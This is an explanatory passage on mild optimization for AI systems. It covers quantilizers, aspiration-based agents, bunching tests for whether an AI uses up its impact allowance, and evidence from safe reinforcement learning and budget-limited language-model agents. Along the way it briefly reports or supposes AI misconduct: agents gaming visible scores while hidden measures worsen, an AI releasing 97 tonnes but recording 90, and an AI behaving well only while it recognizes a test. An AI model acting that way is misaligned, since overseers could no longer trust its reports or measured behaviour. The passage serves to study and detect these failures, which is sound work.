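At the plant, picking evenly from 28 to 212 tonnes would be a disaster, so the choice has to favor ordinary plans. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the *quantilizer* to do this. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over plans, such as one based on how likely a person would be to carry out each plan. It ranks the plans by expected task score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

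Let D(a) be the trusted probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The plans it keeps have a total probability of q, so it has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It drops all the others. So for every plan,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm plan a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all plans gives

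expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, and one that picks from the top hundredth does at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody has specified the harm. If 1 percent of the trusted plans release just under 90 tonnes, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 10 percent chance of choosing one of them. At the plant, the plans with the largest releases also have the highest task scores, so the chance is exactly 10 percent if that 1 percent are the largest releases.

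Suppose the plant's human operators choose releases that follow a bell curve with an average of 40 tonnes and a standard deviation of 15, and that the AI has no other limit.

| Fraction kept, q | Average release (tonnes) | Benefit minus everyday harm | Chance of ruining the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the operators) | 40 | +69 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 66 | +43 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 80 | −1 | 0.3% |
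| 0.001 | 91 | −48 | 3% |

The chance of catastrophe grows tenfold in each row, the most the bound allows. Everyday harm only about doubles over the whole table, because the operators already cause a good deal of it. A quantilizer therefore protects best against harm that trusted plans almost never cause. At this plant, people would be better off if the AI just copied the operators.

Designers can get nearly the same effect by sampling N plans from a trusted distribution and taking the best, according to *Explained simply quantilizers*. A harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, so selection multiplies its probability by at most N. This is the best-of-N selection discussed earlier, where N corresponds to 1/q. The cap applies to each plan separately, so it is stricter than the limits on average drift that Kwa and colleagues studied.

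### When the bound is worth having

*Explained simply quantilizers* considers one theorem the most important part of Taylor's work. It shows that if designers know only that the trusted distribution has a bounded expected harm, no other method can guarantee a better result than a quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, adds that a method can do unlimited harm if it ever picks a plan that has zero probability under the trusted distribution.

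The theorem assumes that the score errs only by leaving out harm. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if the score can also leave out unlimited benefits. For example, careful operators might spend an hour each morning checking the outlets, which prevents leaks but lowers output. Their plans would then fall outside the top tenth, and the quantilizer would drop the checks. When uncounted harm and uncounted benefits are both unlimited, only copying the operators carries a guarantee. If the uncounted harm of any plan has a known maximum but the uncounted benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either copying or maximizing, not from quantilizing.

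Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. A car had to climb out of a valley but earned points for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate only the best-scoring human runs, out of 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. The maximizers all exploited the score and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them every time. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where they had a theoretical guarantee.

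A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps explain why a moderate q can be best. In it, a system can give three answers.

| Answer | Usual probability | True quality | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks informative among the usual answers because it ranks good above fair and the trick answer is rare. A maximizer always gives the trick answer, which has a quality of 0.4. Sampling as usual gives an average quality of 0.74. A quantilizer that keeps the top half (q = 0.5) gives the good answer 96 percent of the time and averages 0.88. At q = 0.1 the average falls to 0.80, and at q = 0.02 the quantilizer gives only the trick answer.

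The measured reward keeps rising as q shrinks, so a designer can't use it to decide where to stop. Demski and Garrabrant raise this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), where they describe q as a knob that seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Recent tests of language models have found the same gap between measured and real performance. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents improved code over many steps, working toward a public score while a second score was hidden from them. The gap between the two scores widened with more steps. Having the agents review their own work reduced the problem in some conditions on one set of tasks, but didn't help consistently on the other. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training agents directly on a visible reward reliably raised that reward but didn't improve a hidden measure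 of safety, and sometimes made it worse. Both results favor stopping early, as long as someone checks a score the AI isn't optimizing.

### Where trusted plans come from

A quantilizer's trusted distribution limits how inventive it can be. If one operator in a million would think of a filter that catches all the waste, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it. Lowering q to one in a million would make the filter likely if it had the highest score, but it would also allow up to a million times the operators' expected harm. *Soft optimizer* raises the same concern about the long run, where a very good outcome may be so unlikely at present that a quantilizer would fall short of it.

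The distribution also has to be safe on average, including its rare plans. Records of past operators would show what people usually did but contain few examples of the worst things people might do, which are exactly what the quantilizer makes more likely. A participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter said that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem. Sampling N plans avoids special training but still requires a model that produces trustworthy plans.

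Taylor's quantilizer is less prone than a satisficer to becoming a maximizer. If handing the work to a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, even if it would raise the score. But this protection depends on what people ordinarily do. If one operator in ten would buy production software that maximizes output, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might buy it every time. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds another agent.

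### Choosing every day

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The bound applies to each choice, and harm that depends on a sequence of choices can grow much faster. Suppose the river is ruined only if the plant releases more than 59 tonnes on five days in a row. The operators exceed 59 tonnes on one day in ten, so if their days are independent, any given five-day stretch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the river. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth each morning exceeds 59 tonnes every day and is certain to ruin the river in five days.

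Designers can have the AI choose a plan for the whole period instead. The chance of ruin over five days is then at most 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the operators' chance. But good and bad days average out over a long plan, so even the best tenth of plans are only slightly better than usual. Over 30 days, the average daily benefit would rise from the operators' 389 to about 428, compared with 574 for a quantilizer that chooses each morning.

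*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, so computation isn't the main obstacle. The paper generalizes a method for repeated games that assumes harms are independent. That kind of assumption doesn't hold for a river that fails only after five bad days in a row.

### Aiming for a target range

Aspiration-based agents don't need a trusted distribution. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces the simplest kind, which tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target, so overshooting is as much a failure as falling short. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend this to several quantities at once in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. People specify a set of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. For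 the plant, they might ask for an expected benefit between 300 and 350 and an expected release of at most 35 tonnes.

The agent first works out a range of expected results that it could still achieve from each situation. It then picks a candidate action by any method and chooses at random between that action and others whose expected results differ from it in other directions, using probabilities that keep the average inside the acceptable set. After each step, it works out a new target for what remains. In a one-day version with a target benefit of 300, the plant's AI might pick 60 tonnes, which brings a benefit of 540, and balance it against releasing nothing. It would then release the 60 tonnes with a probability of five ninths.

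By the same arithmetic, the agent can release 120 tonnes with a probability of 42 percent and nothing otherwise. The expected benefit is again 300, but the river has a 42 percent chance of failing. An upper limit on the expected release would exclude this gamble, but not every gamble like it. Dima and colleagues offer two better remedies. People can add the probability of an unwanted event to the quantities and require it to stay below a small value, and the agent can prefer actions that make the total less variable.

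Because many actions are compatible with the target, the agent can choose safer ones. Dima and colleagues suggest that it avoid situations in which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable, or stay close to a policy learned by watching people. They advise against optimizing either criterion fully, since extreme optimization can go wrong even when it is applied to a safety criterion. Instead, the agent would choose at random, with safer actions more likely. They reason that a random adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

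The method can also make a satisficer milder. If people ask only for some minimum benefit, the agent starts out free to maximize. But its target range can shrink as it goes along. If the top of the range drops below the highest benefit still possible, the agent can no longer maximize.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any target that is achievable in its model of the world. The computing time for each episode grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the model. These results require the model to be finite and correct, with no way for the agent to return to an earlier situation. Their reported experiments measured how quickly the algorithm finds the policies it needs in small random environments and didn't test whether the suggested safety criteria prevent harm.

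## Testing whether a system fills its allowance

Designers can test whether an AI uses up its impact allowance by giving it many tasks and recording the measured impact of each plan it chooses. If the limit doesn't affect the AI's choices, the distribution of impacts will be smooth around the limit. If the AI uses as much of the allowance as it can, many impacts will cluster at or just below the limit, a pattern economists call bunching.

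Under a hard limit of 90 tonnes, the chemical plant's AI releases exactly 90 in 62.5 percent of the range of tasks used earlier. This alone doesn't prove that the limit is the cause, because the plant might also have a storage tank that holds 90 tonnes. A tester should run the same tasks again with a different limit, preferably in a simulator. If the limit rises to 95, an AI that fills its allowance will release exactly 95 tonnes in 56 percent of the tasks, and its releases will no longer cluster at 90. If the tank was the cause, they will still cluster at 90.

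The tester should then repeat everything with a stronger system or more search. In the earlier best-of-N example, a tester who tried only one candidate would see no clustering near the limit, because only 6 percent of releases fall within 5 tonnes of it. That share rises to 33 percent with seven candidates and 99 percent with 75.

### How to measure a pile

*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) uses US tax returns to estimate how strongly reported income responds to tax rates, based on how many taxpayers cluster at kinks. A kink is an income at which the tax rate on the next dollar jumps. A side-effect penalty that starts only above a dead zone creates the same kind of kink for an AI.

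Suppose a tester runs 800 plant tasks with no penalty, and the releases are spread evenly from 60 to 140 tonnes, or 10 tasks per tonne. The designer then adds a penalty of 2 for each tonne above 90. The AI now stops at exactly 90 tonnes in the 200 tasks where it would have released between 90 and 110. In the 300 tasks where it would have released more than 110, it releases 20 tonnes less in each.

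The bunching estimator recovers this response from the second set of releases alone. The tester counts 300 tasks that release between 85 and 95 tonnes. There are 10 tasks per tonne on either side of that window, so a smooth distribution would have only 100 tasks in it. Dividing the excess of 200 tasks by 10 tasks per tonne gives 20 tonnes, the largest cut that the AI made to stay at 90. Each unit of charge therefore lowers the release by about 10 tonnes. The most demanding task would otherwise release 140 tonnes, so the designer can infer that holding every task to 90 would need a charge of 5.

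Saez reported his result as an elasticity, the percentage by which income changes when the share of an extra dollar that people keep changes by 1 percent.

The estimate depends on what would have happened without the kink. If tasks were naturally twice as dense just above 90 tonnes, the same pile of 200 would imply a cut of only 10 tonnes. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, show that the size of the response can't be determined from a kink without further assumptions, although in their model any bunching means that there is some response. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) points out that even this conclusion assumes the distribution would be smooth without the kink, and suggests comparing incomes before and after a threshold changes. AI testers have a large advantage over tax researchers because they can run identical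 tasks with the penalty switched off.

Economists call a threshold a notch if crossing it changes the total amount owed, rather than just the price of the next unit. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied Pakistani tax records, where crossing a cut-off raised a person's total tax at once. It found unusually many taxpayers just below the cut-offs and unusually few just above them.

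In the plant, a flat fine of 20 for releasing more than 90 tonnes has the same effect. The AI again stops at 90 in 200 tasks, but no releases now fall between 90 and 110, because it exceeds 90 only when its preferred release is above 110. Releases between 90 and 94 are not worth the fine in any task, since four extra tonnes bring at most about 19 units of benefit.

The tester can also use that empty range to estimate how often the AI fails to respond to the fine. A smooth distribution would put 40 tasks between 90 and 94 tonnes. If the tester finds 10 there, the AI is ignoring the fine about a quarter of the time, perhaps because it didn't notice it. A pile of 150 tasks would then have been 150/0.75, or 200, if the AI had always responded. The published version of the Pakistani study, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, combines the pile and the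 empty range in this way to estimate how people would behave if nothing prevented them from responding.

### Taxpayers, firms and cities

People fill their allowances much less reliably than the theory predicts. Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the income where people begin to owe tax, but none at any other kink.

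Most employees can't choose their income to the dollar. To stop exactly at a kink, they would have to renegotiate their hours or change jobs, and many don't know where the kinks are. In Pakistan, the clusters of taxpayers were large and sharp, yet most taxpayers in income ranges that made no financial sense stayed there. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that real bunching spreads out around a kink instead of forming a single spike, which makes it hard to separate from ordinary variation.

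An AI that sets its own release to the nearest tonne is more like the self-employed, particularly if its instructions state the limit. But some of the bunching among the self-employed may be misreporting, since Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could account for their bunching. An AI could produce the same pattern by releasing 97 tonnes and recording 90.

Chinese cities used to count a day as a "blue sky" day if their air pollution index was 100 or lower, and officials had reason to want many of them. The economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang reported in 2014 that about half of the cities they examined had published suspicious particle pollution readings around the cut-off. A cluster of reported readings just below the cut-off doesn't establish that the air was cleaner, so a tester needs a second measurement that the tested system can't influence.

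Companies sometimes change their actual behavior to stay below a threshold. Many French labor laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many firms just below that size and a sharp drop in the number above it. A firm can stay at 49 by not hiring, which is easier than adjusting a salary to the dollar.

Piles can also outlast the rule that caused them. In *Earnings Adjustment Frictions*, Gelber, Jones and Sacks (2016) studied a US rule that reduces the Social Security benefits of people who earn more than a set amount. Some people kept earning about that amount after the rule stopped applying to them. An AI trained for a long time under a limit of 90 tonnes might likewise keep releasing 90 tonnes after the limit changes. The pile would then reflect a habit of the kind Turner described, and the tester would have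 to retrain the AI under the new limit to find out whether the pile moves with it.

### Simulated robots with a cost limit

The clearest evidence on AI comes from safe reinforcement learning, in which researchers train an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit. OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) established a common set of tasks in which simulated robots seek goals and incur costs when they run into hazards. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues built a faster benchmark of the same kind in *CRAX* (2026). They trained agents on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode, using seven methods that take cost into account and one that ignores it.

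The table gives average final costs on the easiest versions of four tasks. PPO ignores cost, and each of the other four methods enforces the limit in its own way.

| Method | Reach goals | Push a block | Reach with an arm | Run as a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.4 | 227.7 | 84.8 | 1,153.0 |
| PPOLag | 24.9 | 17.6 | 23.9 | 12.0 |
| P3O | 25.2 | 26.7 | 24.6 | 19.3 |
| FOCOPS | 25.1 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 3.1 |
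| CRPO | 24.8 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 29.0 |

In the first task, all four methods that enforce the limit ended with costs within 0.2 of it, whereas an agent that ignores cost would have reached four times the limit. Tomilin and colleagues also lowered PPOLag's limit to 15 and raised it to 35, and its costs changed with the limit in every task tested. Lowering the limit by 10 reduced the reward more than raising it by 10 increased it, as diminishing returns would predict.

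Their tuning experiments approximate the test with a stronger system. In the block-pushing task, they reduced a setting that controls how far each training update can change the agent. PPOLag's reward rose from 25 to 81, while its cost went from 24.6 to 24.9. Two other methods improved by similar amounts, and their costs also stayed within 1 of the limit. These agents became far better at the task but caused no less harm.

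In the humanoid column, however, FOCOPS finished at a cost of only 3.1 because it barely learned to run. In two other tasks, even PPO stayed below 25, so the limit wasn't binding. Skilled agents don't always approach the limit, either. The agent SACLag settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4 in two tasks where PPOLag used most of its allowance and earned more reward.

Training methods help to create the pile-up of results near the limit. Many of them keep adjusting a penalty weight, as Ramirez and colleagues recommend. In one experiment in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the weight rose by 0.01 after each episode that broke the constraint and fell by 0.01 after each episode that didn't. Such a weight settles only when about half of the episodes break the constraint, unless it falls to zero first. Other rules compare the average cost with the limit and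 settle when the two are equal. If an agent stays safely below the limit, the penalty therefore keeps weakening until the agent's cost rises again.

Researchers generally want a system to fill its allowance. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the usual convention that an agent is safe if its average cost is at or below the limit. Tomilin and colleagues count a win for the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25, and criticize some agents because they "underutilize the available safety budget". That is reasonable when harm up to the limit really is acceptable. It also means that the field selects for methods that use their full allowance, so a designer who adopts one unchanged should expect the plant to run at its limit.

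The limit applies to average cost, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this doesn't guarantee that each run stays under it. Final costs also don't show how far a system exceeded the limit during training. In the humanoid running task, P3O finished at a cost of 19.3, but the amount by which it exceeded the limit, averaged over all of training, was more than the full allowance of 25.

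### A penalty that loosens after every safe step

Overman and Bayati adjust a penalty weight like AUP's while the agent is at work, so that nobody has to choose it in advance. The designer picks a target rate of violations, and after each step the weight changes by this rule:

new weight = old weight + η × (loss − target)

The loss is 0 if the step was safe and above 0 if it wasn't, and η sets how fast the weight moves.

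One test of whether a system fills its allowance used a text adventure game in which a language model could lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. Each setting had 10 runs of 100 steps, and only avoidable violations counted as losses.

| Target rate | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rate rose with the target each time, which is what a tester looks for when moving a limit. The rate for the strictest target was slightly high, probably because the weight started at zero and had little time to rise in 100 steps. With the 15 percent target, the agent used slightly less than its full allowance and earned no less reward than it did without a penalty, so some of the violations in the runs without a penalty had not increased its reward. Rewards varied a good deal between runs,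 so the smaller differences in the last column could be due to chance.

An agent tends to use the permitted rate because of how the rule adjusts the weight. In these runs η was 0.1, so with a target of 10 percent, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, and each safe step lowers it by 0.01. Nine safe steps therefore cancel one violation. If the agent goes longer than that without a violation, the weight keeps falling until some violation is worth its penalty again. The rate stays below the target only if the agent has too few violations worth committing even when the penalty is very weak.

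This works well for harms that are frequent and minor, because the designer can say how many are tolerable and get roughly that number. Overman and Bayati warn that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions for those. At the plant, a target of 1 percent per day would permit three or four ruined rivers a year. After each one, 99 safe days would bring the weight back to its previous level. The rule responds only to losses that have already happened, so it would keep loosening the penalty until the first catastrophe.

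### Language-model agents and stated limits

An agent built on a language model often receives its limit as a sentence in its instructions. Evaluations from 2026 have mostly studied limits on money, computing or the number of actions, rather than limits on harm. Users may be happy for an agent to use its whole budget, but these evaluations still show whether agents notice a limit and how close to it they work.

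The most direct evidence comes from travel planning. In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on three leading models to plan trips with at most a 10 percent chance of going over budget. The agents could estimate that chance with a tool that tested each plan on 2,000 simulated sets of prices. When the researchers checked the plans on fresh prices, 54 percent had a true chance of going over budget between 9 and 11 percent. Depending on the agent, 15 to 30 percent of the plans exceeded the 10 percent limit, nearly all by less than one percentage point.

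Some plans cluster just below the limit because the researchers deliberately included budgets so tight that even the cheapest acceptable trip would come close to it. The overruns have another cause, described in the discussion of margins. Each agent adjusted its plan until it just passed on the 2,000 price sets it could see, so the chosen plans looked slightly safer on those prices than they were. Adding a checker that used the same price sets reduced the overruns by at most two points. A stricter test on fresh prices eliminated them, but it also rejected more than half of the agents' plans because those plans left no room for error.

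Dev and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own planning program, which uses a language model only to read requests and explain answers. With its final safety check turned off, 22 percent of its plans failed on fresh prices, including 81 percent of those within half a percent of the budget. The researchers then moved the limit by requiring between an 80 and a 99 percent chance of staying within budget, but the plans still clustered just inside the new limit.

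Working that close to a limit is dangerous when the model of the world is wrong. In a further test, prices varied 25 percent more than the program assumed, and only 0.7 percent of its plans stayed within the limit, even though all of them had passed its final check. A cruder method that divided the budget in advance and left part of it unspent kept 60 percent of its plans within the limit.

Other agents hardly react to a limit until something stops them. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested coding agents with a budget of about 1,500 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. When nothing enforced the budget, agents that were told about it used about 9,300 tokens per task, compared with 10,100 for agents that weren't told of one. When a program enforced the budget, telling the agents about it didn't help them solve more problems.

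Their experiment also included a control that other testers should copy. Some agents worked under the enforced budget, but their instructions contained an irrelevant sentence about the evaluation instead of a statement of the budget. That sentence alone raised the share of problems solved by 7.2 percentage points compared with adding no sentence. A tester who adds a limit to an AI's instructions and sees its behavior change can't attribute the change to the limit without also trying a neutral sentence of the same length.

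Training makes agents much more responsive to their allowance. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes extra training for two small models that could see their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before this training, the larger model stayed within its token budget less than half the time. After training with penalties for overspending, the agents generally used more steps and tokens when their budget was larger. Their calls to other programs were also limited, but the number of calls depended mostly on how hard the task was and hardly changed with the allowance.

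A system's design can matter as much as its training. In *Vibe Building* (2026), agents that design structures could consult an evaluator only a fixed number of times. Agents without a built-in step for managing this allowance used all of it on 58 to 92 percent of their answers. A system with such a step used all of it on at most 6.4 percent of its answers with each of four language models.

Greater general ability doesn't guarantee a better sense of the limit either. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading agents could predict how much more of a resource they would need. Task skill and budget awareness were only weakly correlated, at about 0.35. A stronger model may search harder and still misjudge the limit, so a tester can't assume that the clustering of results just below it will increase steadily from one model to the next.

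### When no pile appears

An AI's results may not cluster just below a limit because the limit is too loose to matter. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), one agent had a spending cap of $5 per task on a set of computer tasks and never spent more than $2.66. A second agent had no cap on the same tasks and spent as much as $12.66 on one of them. A $5 cap would have constrained the second agent, so a result for one system doesn't carry over to another. A tester can check whether the limit is too loose by lowering it until it clearly gets in the way. If the results still don't cluster below it, the AI either can't tell where the limit is or isn't searching for the highest score.

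Small piles are also easy to miss. In the example with 800 tasks, a smooth distribution puts about 100 of them between 85 and 95 tonnes, but the count could easily be 80 or 120 by chance. An AI that deliberately filled its allowance in 2 percent of tasks would add only 16. With only 80 tasks, even an AI that did so in 5 percent of them would probably go undetected. If the measure is noisy, the pile spreads out, and the tester has to look for it in a wider window that contains more ordinary tasks.

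Agents that learn by trial and error also need several separate training runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error on final results was about 90 percent of the average with two runs, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. In two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, so the results looked more certain than they did after 20 runs.

The tasks may also be too easy, as they were at the plant with fewer customers. An AI that recognizes a test might hold back until the test is over, so designers should keep plotting its impacts after it is deployed.

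A smooth spread of impacts doesn't mean the impacts are small. In the plant example, the quadratic charge left no pile of outcomes just below the threshold, yet people were slightly worse off on average than if the plant had stayed shut. Testers therefore need to look at the level of harm as well as the shape of the plot. They also need to plot harm itself, because a plot of tonnes would make the earlier switch from oxygen to poison look like an improvement.
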